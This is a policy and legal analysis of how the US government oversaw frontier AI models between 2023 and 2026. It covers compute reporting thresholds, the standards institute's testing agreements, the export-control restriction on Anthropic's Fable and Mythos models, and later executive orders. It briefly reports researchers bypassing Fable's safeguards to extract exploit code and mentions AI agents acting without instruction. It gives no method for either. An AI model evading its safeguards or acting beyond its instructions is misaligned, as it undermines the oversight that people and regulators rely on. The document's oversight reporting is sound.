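A company had to describe its current and planned training of these models and how it protected that training from attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. It also had to submit the results of its red-team tests and explain what it had done about the dangers it found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

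Biden left the Secretary to define which models and clusters counted. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. A cluster counted if its machines had fast enough connections and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second.

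Under the cluster threshold, Commerce would have learned about any cluster able to train a model at the general model threshold in about a month or less. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train such a model at full speed. Training never uses a cluster's full theoretical speed, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days.

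The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. It estimates about 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, five times the threshold. Biden evidently aimed the threshold at the generation of models after GPT-4. But the reporting duty no longer applied when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, because Trump had revoked the order nearly six months earlier.

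The threshold also measured the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model was. A developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with less computation could have stayed below 10^26 operations and reported nothing, even if the model otherwise met Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

### The power to demand information

Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that he was mainly using section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555). That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the act. President Barack Obama delegated this power to Commerce in 2012.

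Commerce had begun demanding reports by 29 January 2024 but published almost nothing about what it asked. Raimondo described the exercise as a survey that required companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the department had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers before it proposed a permanent rule.

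The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that rule on 11 September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have added AI reporting to the bureau's regulations on industrial surveys. Companies whose training runs or computing clusters exceeded set thresholds would have had to notify BIS every quarter, and those with nothing to report would have had to confirm it, according to an entry of the same title (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. BIS said it needed the information to ensure that the technology was safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks.

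AGORA's entry, based on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as not finalised. Two months later Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. This removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal section 705 or cancel Obama's delegation, so a later Secretary could have demanded similar reports without a new AI law. But Congress had last renewed the act in 2019, for a term ending in September 2025, and any demand after that would have needed another renewal.

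### Reporting a test and submitting to one

Suppose a developer had tested its new model and found that it gave useful help with a biological weapon in 12 of 50 attempts. Section 4.2 would have required the developer to send Commerce that result, but not to let anyone from Commerce repeat the test, ask different questions or try a version without safeguards. Officials would have had to accept the developer's figure without checking it, or ask the institute to seek access by agreement.

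Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, Biden required companies to report only the results of testing that a company "has conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. A company could therefore report less by testing less, and one that had run no such tests had no results to report. Once the guidance existed, the reports were to cover a model's performance in tests based on it. NIST's voluntary guidance would then have shaped what companies had to report, though Biden did not clearly order them to run the tests.

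The 2024 memorandum did not fully connect the two systems either. Its 30-day deadline for sharing results covered tests that agencies had conducted or funded. The companies ran and paid for their own tests, so the deadline apparently did not cover their reports to BIS. The two offices could still share information voluntarily.

Officials might get around this by using Section 705, which lets them inspect a company's property as well as its records, because model weights are property. But testing a model goes beyond inspecting it, since testers send it thousands of requests, running the company's product on expensive computers to produce information that did not exist before. A court might accept that as inspection, but it would be a much larger claim of authority than the demand for reports.

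### Whether Biden stretched the act

Opponents of the order argued that Biden was using the Defense Production Act, which Congress had written to get things made, to restrain an industry, and that AI was not a national emergency. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the reporting duty was legal, but Bullock and colleagues noted in July 2024 that nobody had yet sued.

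They thought both arguments were weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency. At most, the information has to be relevant to "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened and which now includes the protection of critical infrastructure. They also regarded safety testing as a normal part of producing a sophisticated product. They cited a 2018 BIS survey on the C-17 military transport aircraft that included more than ten pages on what manufacturers paid for physical and computer security.

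The doubts specific to the survey concerned how long the reporting duty would last. BIS had usually used section 705 for one-time studies of an industry, and its previous assessment of the AI sector dated from 1994, but Biden wanted reports indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys, saying in 1992 that they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty was.

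The C-17 comparison only partly supports Biden's position, because the Air Force flies the C-17, while most chatbot customers are outside defence. A single survey about AI and national security seems safe under section 705, but quarterly reports from commercial developers, with no end date, would have been harder to defend in court.

### What else could reach a developer

Bullock and colleagues looked for any existing law that officials might use to track or license AI hardware, model training or model release. They deliberately included some far-fetched candidates. Their July 2024 estimates cover how likely officials were to use each power for those purposes, not who would win in court.

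| Law | Who could use it | What it allows | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII (including section 705) | Commerce, for section 705 | Demands for information | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Commerce and five other departments | Priority for some contracts; allocation of materials and services | Reasonably likely |
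| Export Administration Regulations | BIS | Licences for exports, including software | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | Control of dealings with foreigners in an emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president | Seizure or shutdown of devices in an emergency | Unlikely |
| Conditions on federal funding | The agency that pays | Duties for contractors and perhaps grant recipients | Reasonably likely |
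| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Action against unfair or deceptive practices; industry studies | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Atomic Energy Act | Department of Energy | Ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without a new law |

NIST administers none of these laws. Truman's 1950 reorganisation plan might have allowed a Secretary of Commerce to have the institute send out the section 705 surveys, but BIS already had experience with them, so Commerce had little reason to do so. The companies whose cooperation the institute needed would also have seen it as an enforcer.

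The government could use several of these powers to impose something close to a compulsory test. The president might use the emergency economic powers to require American developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, if a court accepted that the law's exemption for "informational materials" did not protect AI models. An agency buying a model could insist on testing it, but a developer could avoid the test by turning down the contract. BIS could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety requirements, although no administration has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War.

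Export controls are harder to apply to a company that puts its model weights online for anyone to download, because it has two defences that a company with a secret model mostly lacks. BIS generally does not control software that its owner has published without restrictions, and in the 1990s courts struck down controls on publishing encryption code as a violation of free speech. Bullock and colleagues thought the free speech argument might be weaker for weights than for source code, since people cannot read weights and only computers use them.

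They concluded that existing law could not support a comprehensive licensing system for AI but could support parts of one, mostly through BIS.

### The argument that a president cannot mandate vetting

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argued that the Trump administration could not compel developers to undergo the reviews it was considering in May 2026. They examined three statutes and quickly dismissed two, the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act, because using either to make American companies submit to review would strain the text further than courts would probably accept.

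They argued that the Defense Production Act was a poor basis for ordering a developer to hand over a model. Title I covers contracts needed for national defence, and Title III covers payments to companies to produce critical goods. That leaves Title VII, which they called a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act. They read its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and thought an order to hand over a model had too little connection with a particular defence programme. They wrote that Biden's order used the act to require model testing. It actually required reports, which strengthens their argument because the order sets no precedent for compelling a test.

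Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary period of two or three weeks before release for the institute to test models with significant new abilities. If it found a serious cyber danger, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. That agency's director could then decide whether a significant incident was imminent and, if so, use an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect themselves. As an example, they said that a developer that skipped the test and released a model just before the November elections would face accusations of having helped hackers. They expected fear of such headlines, and of a stricter law, to persuade companies to take part.

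This was a sensible use of the institute's position, since it would turn a finding into action without requiring anything of the developer. It would help people defend themselves against a forthcoming model, but would not stop the model's release. Ball and Frazier's list of statutes also left out export control law, which Commerce used five and a half weeks later.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

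Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice.

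Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without a published draft or public comment. BIS had sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that such letters did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

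On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of trusted organisations and to let its own foreign employees use it. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, ending a formal restriction that had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The licence requirement covered every foreign person, so even a Canadian accountant needed a licence to use Fable. Mayer Brown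 found a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but called it unprecedented to use these grounds for such a broad requirement.

It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable to check a program for faults, the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the engineer receives an answer but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not give the government that power.

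Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out Commerce's best reply, which concerns "distillation". A foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually transfer the technology itself. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the export regulations do not treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make access to software an export, it is hard to see why it should do so for AI.

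Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offered Commerce another argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if the model does not. That would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify blocking all answers to all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its text weakened this argument because it named the two models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

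Commerce had earlier moved in the opposite direction. The Biden administration had written a rule to control exports of model weights, which are much easier to describe as technology than a chatbot conversation is. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Anthropic complied with the letter the same evening. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had to resolve these questions. A legally doubtful letter can thus have most of its effect before a judge considers it, especially if the company that receives it prefers to negotiate.

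### What part the institute played

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that older and weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

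The dispute was about measurement. Someone needed to run the technique on Fable and on a set of models already on sale to find out whether Fable gave an attacker anything new. The institute had the staff and agreements to run that test.

When the House committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the institute's function. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Transformer reports that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the restriction, though listeners could easily have concluded from Kessler's answers that they had led to it. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities,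 but the decision came out of a struggle among Sacks, senior White House and Treasury officials and business leaders.

Kessler identified the office that assesses models but did not claim that it had recommended the letter, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's version fits Transformer's better. The company says that the institute's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the institute already thought so on 12 June, its evidence weighed against a worldwide restriction. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting the praise and does not say when the tests took place. In June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments.

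The institute seems to have had a clearer role in ending the restriction. Anthropic trained a new filter, which the institute's researchers tested. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Lutnick said the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. "Approve" is a word a licensing authority would use, and Commerce was using it four weeks after Trump signed an order that stopped short of requiring licences for AI models.

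### Whether testing was still voluntary

Submitting a model to the institute was voluntary in a narrow legal sense. Lutnick's letter required a licence for access by foreigners but did not require Anthropic to submit a model. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Without claiming that it could, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's order.

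Before June 2026, a developer that refused to let the institute test its next model risked bad publicity and perhaps a future law. Now BIS could also send it a letter on the day of release that cuts off its foreign customers and many of its own engineers from the model. If the company applied for a licence, BIS could ask for test results before deciding. The company could still refuse the test, but it might lose most of its market as a result.

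The settlement with Anthropic shows how the two kinds of power can combine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, in which he wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its current and future models. On the same day, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. Although some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway, it made the promises while Commerce was deciding whether the company could sell its best product.

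Two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after a government request but no letter. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The institute had never had that kind of control over a release.

One reasonable defence of this pressure is that many voluntary arrangements work because the alternative is worse, and companies might take testing more seriously if another government office can act on a dangerous result. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, with transparent rules and a basis in technical facts. It argued that the June letter met none of those conditions. Representative Gregory Meeks similarly objected to the use of private letters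 to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all of them.

The defence also assumes that cooperation protects a company, but Anthropic's experience gives little support for that. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and it received the letter three days after the release. A developer might conclude that refusing a test is risky but that accepting one would not protect it. It might also worry about what a test finds, because NIST's AI statute does not prevent the institute from passing results to BIS. The finding that led to the June letter came from Amazon's researchers, not the institute's, but a future finding could come from a test the developer had agreed to.

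## What happened to the role when the presidential directives were withdrawn

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025 and rescinded the 2024 memorandum in June 2026. The institute kept testing models after both dates, which is fairly good evidence that its ability to test came from NIST's statutes and the developers' consent. Its position as the whole government's contact was less secure, because NIST's statutes alone had never been enough to establish it.

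### The 2023 order goes first

Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day he returned to office (through EO 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service). This cancelled the AI tasks for Commerce and NIST that had led to the institute's creation, but the memorandum stayed in force. The institute therefore remained the government's primary point of contact by presidential instruction, and other agencies still had to send it their test results.

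NIST also kept its statutory functions and budget. It later renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the revocation evidently had not ended them.

Outsiders know little about what the institute tested in the following months. The memorandum's first testing deadline passed in April 2025, but the institute did not have to publish the results. In July 2026, Transformer cited two people familiar with the institute's work in reporting that the institute was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The report is second-hand, but it fits NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

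### Lutnick's designation

When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also named it industry's primary point of contact. The memorandum, which was still in force, had already given it that role, but the Department of Commerce's announcement did not mention the memorandum.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a web page for experts who want to join the institute's projects, also credits Lutnick with giving the institute the role. NIST did the same when it announced the testing agreements of May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum. The motive may have been political, since Trump's appointees had little reason to advertise a Biden directive. But crediting Lutnick meant that Commerce already had its own basis for the role when the memorandum was rescinded.

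Biden had asked the institute to arrange tests of frontier models, whereas Lutnick gave it testing and "collaborative research" on commercial AI systems, whether or not they were near the cutting edge. He kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks" but did not mention autonomy or civil rights. He also asked the institute to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Congress had told NIST to take part in developing AI standards, but opposing other countries' regulation is closer to diplomacy than to NIST's measurement work.

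Lutnick's designation could not bind the NSA or the Energy Department, although he announced the institute as the contact "within the U.S. Government". He said he was acting under Trump's direction, but he was describing plans for his own department, and Trump's backing for them was not an instruction to other agencies. For the next year, only Biden's memorandum bound those agencies.

### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

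Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the institute lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The plan did not give the institute more authority, and NIST still had to rely on its own statutes and money to carry out the recommendations.

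NIST still treated them as tasks. It invited experts to help the institute carry out the plan as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profits. NIST also lists an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the non-profit OpenMined, and a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

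The two agreements show what the institute could arrange without a presidential directive. The General Services Administration agreed to cooperate without being ordered to, but it had an obvious use for the institute's help in judging AI products. An intelligence agency with its own testers would have less reason to sign.

### What NSPM-11 took away

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Unlike Biden, Trump did not address his memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, and the published text does not mention NIST or the institute.

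The rescission ended the duties Biden created, but Commerce kept the powers it had independently of his directives. Section 7 expressly preserves the authority that the law gives to departments. The effect therefore differed across parts of the role.

| Part of the role | Support just before 5 June 2026 | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for developers | Biden's instruction and Lutnick's designation | Lutnick's designation |
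| Unclassified tests before release | Biden's instruction, NIST's statutes and developers' consent | NIST's statutes and developers' consent |
| Receiving other agencies' test results | Biden's instruction to those agencies | The agencies' agreement |
| Passing other agencies' warnings to developers | Biden's instruction | NIST's power to give technical advice, if the agency shares its findings |
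| Annual report to the president | Biden's instruction | No public requirement |

Lutnick's designation appears to have survived the memorandum's withdrawal. He had not presented it as a way of carrying out the memorandum, and Commerce went on using it, though someone might argue that it was "associated guidance" and fell with the memorandum. The effect of the classified annex, which Trump ordered within 90 days, is less certain. The annex might require agencies to cooperate with the institute or give it work without the public knowing.

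Trump did not reassign the institute's whole role. Most of NSPM-11 is about the government's own use of AI, including the standard methods that the NSA and others must develop for testing systems used in national security. Biden had also kept that kind of testing outside the institute's role.

The overlap is in section 4(c), where Trump told the Secretary of War (his title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships within 120 days with willing AI companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships were meant to protect American models from theft and copying, but could also include joint red-team exercises. Trump asked agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", and did not name a primary contact.

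### Who leads under the 2026 order

Three days earlier, Trump had put other offices in charge of testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered a classified process for this testing and a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to the most capable models. The Secretary of the Treasury, the NSA (through the Secretary of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (through the Secretary of Homeland Security), had 60 days to do this work.

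These officials must consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" NIST's director, and several White House officials. They need not follow NIST's view. The order does not mention the institute.

Subsection (a) is unclear about who decides which models the framework covers. The lead agencies are to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult a shorter list of officials that leaves out NIST. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and Trump did not specify who applies it to a particular model.

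The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats both decisions as the NSA director's. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, reads the passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. The Federation's reading is the most workable, because somebody has to apply the threshold and Trump named no one else. None of these readings lets the institute decide.

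Under subsection (b), a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Officials can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Officials could have it from 1 September, and the banks would have a month to repair weaknesses in their systems before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that handed over the model on 29 September would still fit the order's description.

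The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These could limit what a regulator may do with the information, and NIST's AI statute has no such limits. But Trump also included the standard clause that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer would want those limits in a signed agreement.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves whatever authority departments have under those laws. Ten days later, when Lutnick required licences for foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, he relied on export control law, so section 3(c) did not prevent him from doing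 so.

Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A developer that wanted to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen could not use this framework, so an agreement with the institute remained the obvious route. The institute could also still run unclassified cyber tests alongside the NSA's classified ones, though a developer with a few weeks before launch might not want to support both.

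### A framework without a public text

Stanciuc reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the administration had completed the framework by its deadline and was discussing next steps. Officials do not appear to have published it. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still relying on the text of the order, and pointed out that it did not publicly define a covered frontier model and that there were no public criteria for trusted partners.

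Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who wrote the Federation's analysis, objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The objection also applies to the institute, which designs and runs its own tests. But outsiders can examine an unclassified method if the institute publishes it, while very few could examine a classified one.

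The institute may have a larger part in the framework than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of benchmarking, or how agencies would pay for their new duties. Transformer relayed a report that the institute would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The institute had testers and working relationships with developers, so the lead agencies could ask for its help, but they could also stop doing so.

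### Signs of decline and signs of work

Even before Trump rescinded the memorandum, being the primary contact by presidential directive evidently gave the institute little protection from the White House or its own department. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the explanation. In May, Commerce took down a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason.

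Burns's removal was easier because no statute created his post or set its term. The missing web page matters less because deleting an announcement does not end an agreement. NIST had also emailed the announcement to its subscribers, and a copy of the email remained online.

The halt in publication had more to do with the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the institute in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter asking White House officials Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let the institute publish as much as possible. Budd argued that the institute's research helped American companies build better models and benchmarks. NIST's statutes allow such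 reports but do not require them, so the halt was probably lawful.

The halt was not complete, however. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release that June, and puts its overall capabilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made an exception.

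Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. In an August letter to Commerce, Democratic representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the institute had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of these models. Khanna (2026) blamed the administration for unpredictable leadership at the institute and warned that the government might fail to notice Chinese disinformation.

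The GLM-5.2 report shows that the institute still had people who could test a model, but it is not evidence of relations with developers, because testers can download an open-weight model without asking the developer. The institute's testing of Anthropic's Fable 5 is better evidence of the contact role. Later in June, after the memorandum had been withdrawn, Anthropic was still giving the institute access to test the model's improved safeguards, although the company had strong reasons to do so while Commerce was restricting its sales.

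Testing did not give the institute much influence. Transformer repeats a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked at the institute. Its head at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head then also served as acting director.

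### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order indirectly changed the institute's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that this order amends no statute and does not require agencies to change existing contracts. NIST's AI functions and the testing agreements could therefore continue. Trump also asked for a bill defining super intelligence to be drafted by late November. A narrower definition could reduce the scope of laws that use the present one, perhaps including NIST's, but only Congress could enact it.

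On the same day, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and accept outside audits. The accord is voluntary and left the institute's legal position unchanged. But Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role remained for government testing if companies relied on internal teams and hired evaluators. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit those evaluators' access or choose not to use them. They can do nearly the same to the institute, though they do not choose its staff or pay for its tests.

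On 4 October, Trump announced a more direct rival for the contact role, the Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he wrote that it would coordinate the government's "engagement" with several groups, including "Super Intelligence Companies". National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

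The two roles would be compatible if the Force coordinated policy and left testing to the institute. Its reported charter goes somewhat further. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists standards for advanced models among the subjects of a report due in 120 days, and says the group will consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. If the Force itself began to negotiate access to models, Lutnick's designation would have little effect outside Commerce.

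The institute continued to work with the security agencies that autumn. On 16 October it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government guidance on reducing the risks of such agents. The practices include building ways to stop an agent quickly and assessing the risks before starting a training run. Biden's memorandum no longer required these agencies to coordinate, but evidently they could still do so to some extent by agreement.

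In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the institute had recently been working under an informal request to report to a White House office. The request gives the White House more influence over the testers, but an informal reporting line does not transfer NIST's statutory functions.

### Whom a developer would call

In November 2026, NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described the institute as industry's primary point of contact within the US government. This was accurate within Commerce, because Lutnick had designated the institute as that contact and no public document withdrew the designation. Other agencies had no known legal duty to treat it that way.

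Suppose a developer finished a model that month with unusual skill in both virology and hacking. The developer would probably still call the institute about the virology, since the institute had the agreements and no public directive gave that testing to anyone else. The developer would need a decision under the framework, most likely from the NSA, to find out whether the model's hacking skills made it "covered". For help protecting the model from theft, NSPM-11 points to the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

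Under Biden's 30-day rule, the institute would have received the NSA's results, but neither public directive of June 2026 contains such a rule. A developer might receive a finding about viruses from one office and one about hacking from another, when neither office has seen the other's results.

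## What Congress was asked to put into law

Congress could have passed a law setting what the NSA and the institute must tell each other about a model, regardless of who was president. But it had never passed a law creating the institute, and most critics of the arrangement began there. They linked the lack of a law to unreliable funding, difficulty in hiring, weak standing among other agencies and vulnerability to each change of president.

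### What the missing statute cost

The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's total of about $15 million for 2026 includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology. A loan is a poor way to pay for staff who must test new models every year, because the money runs out and agencies normally have to repay it.

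Low funding makes it harder to hire. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the institute to attract them for "tours of duty". Joining an office that might not outlast the next election is risky for them, and Transformer suggests a statute would help by making the institute more stable.

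Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bills, was more concerned about changes of president. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". A new administration could also change the institute without abolishing it, as had already happened once, when the institute was given a new name and different priorities. Officials had also removed its director after four days and stopped most of its publications. A statute would prevent those things only if Congress wrote it to do so.

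### From the 2024 campaign to the bills of 2026

In October 2024, the month of Biden's memorandum, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits sent a letter asking congressional leaders to authorise the institute before the end of the year. The trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, later argued that a permanent technical agency would support both innovation and trust in AI.

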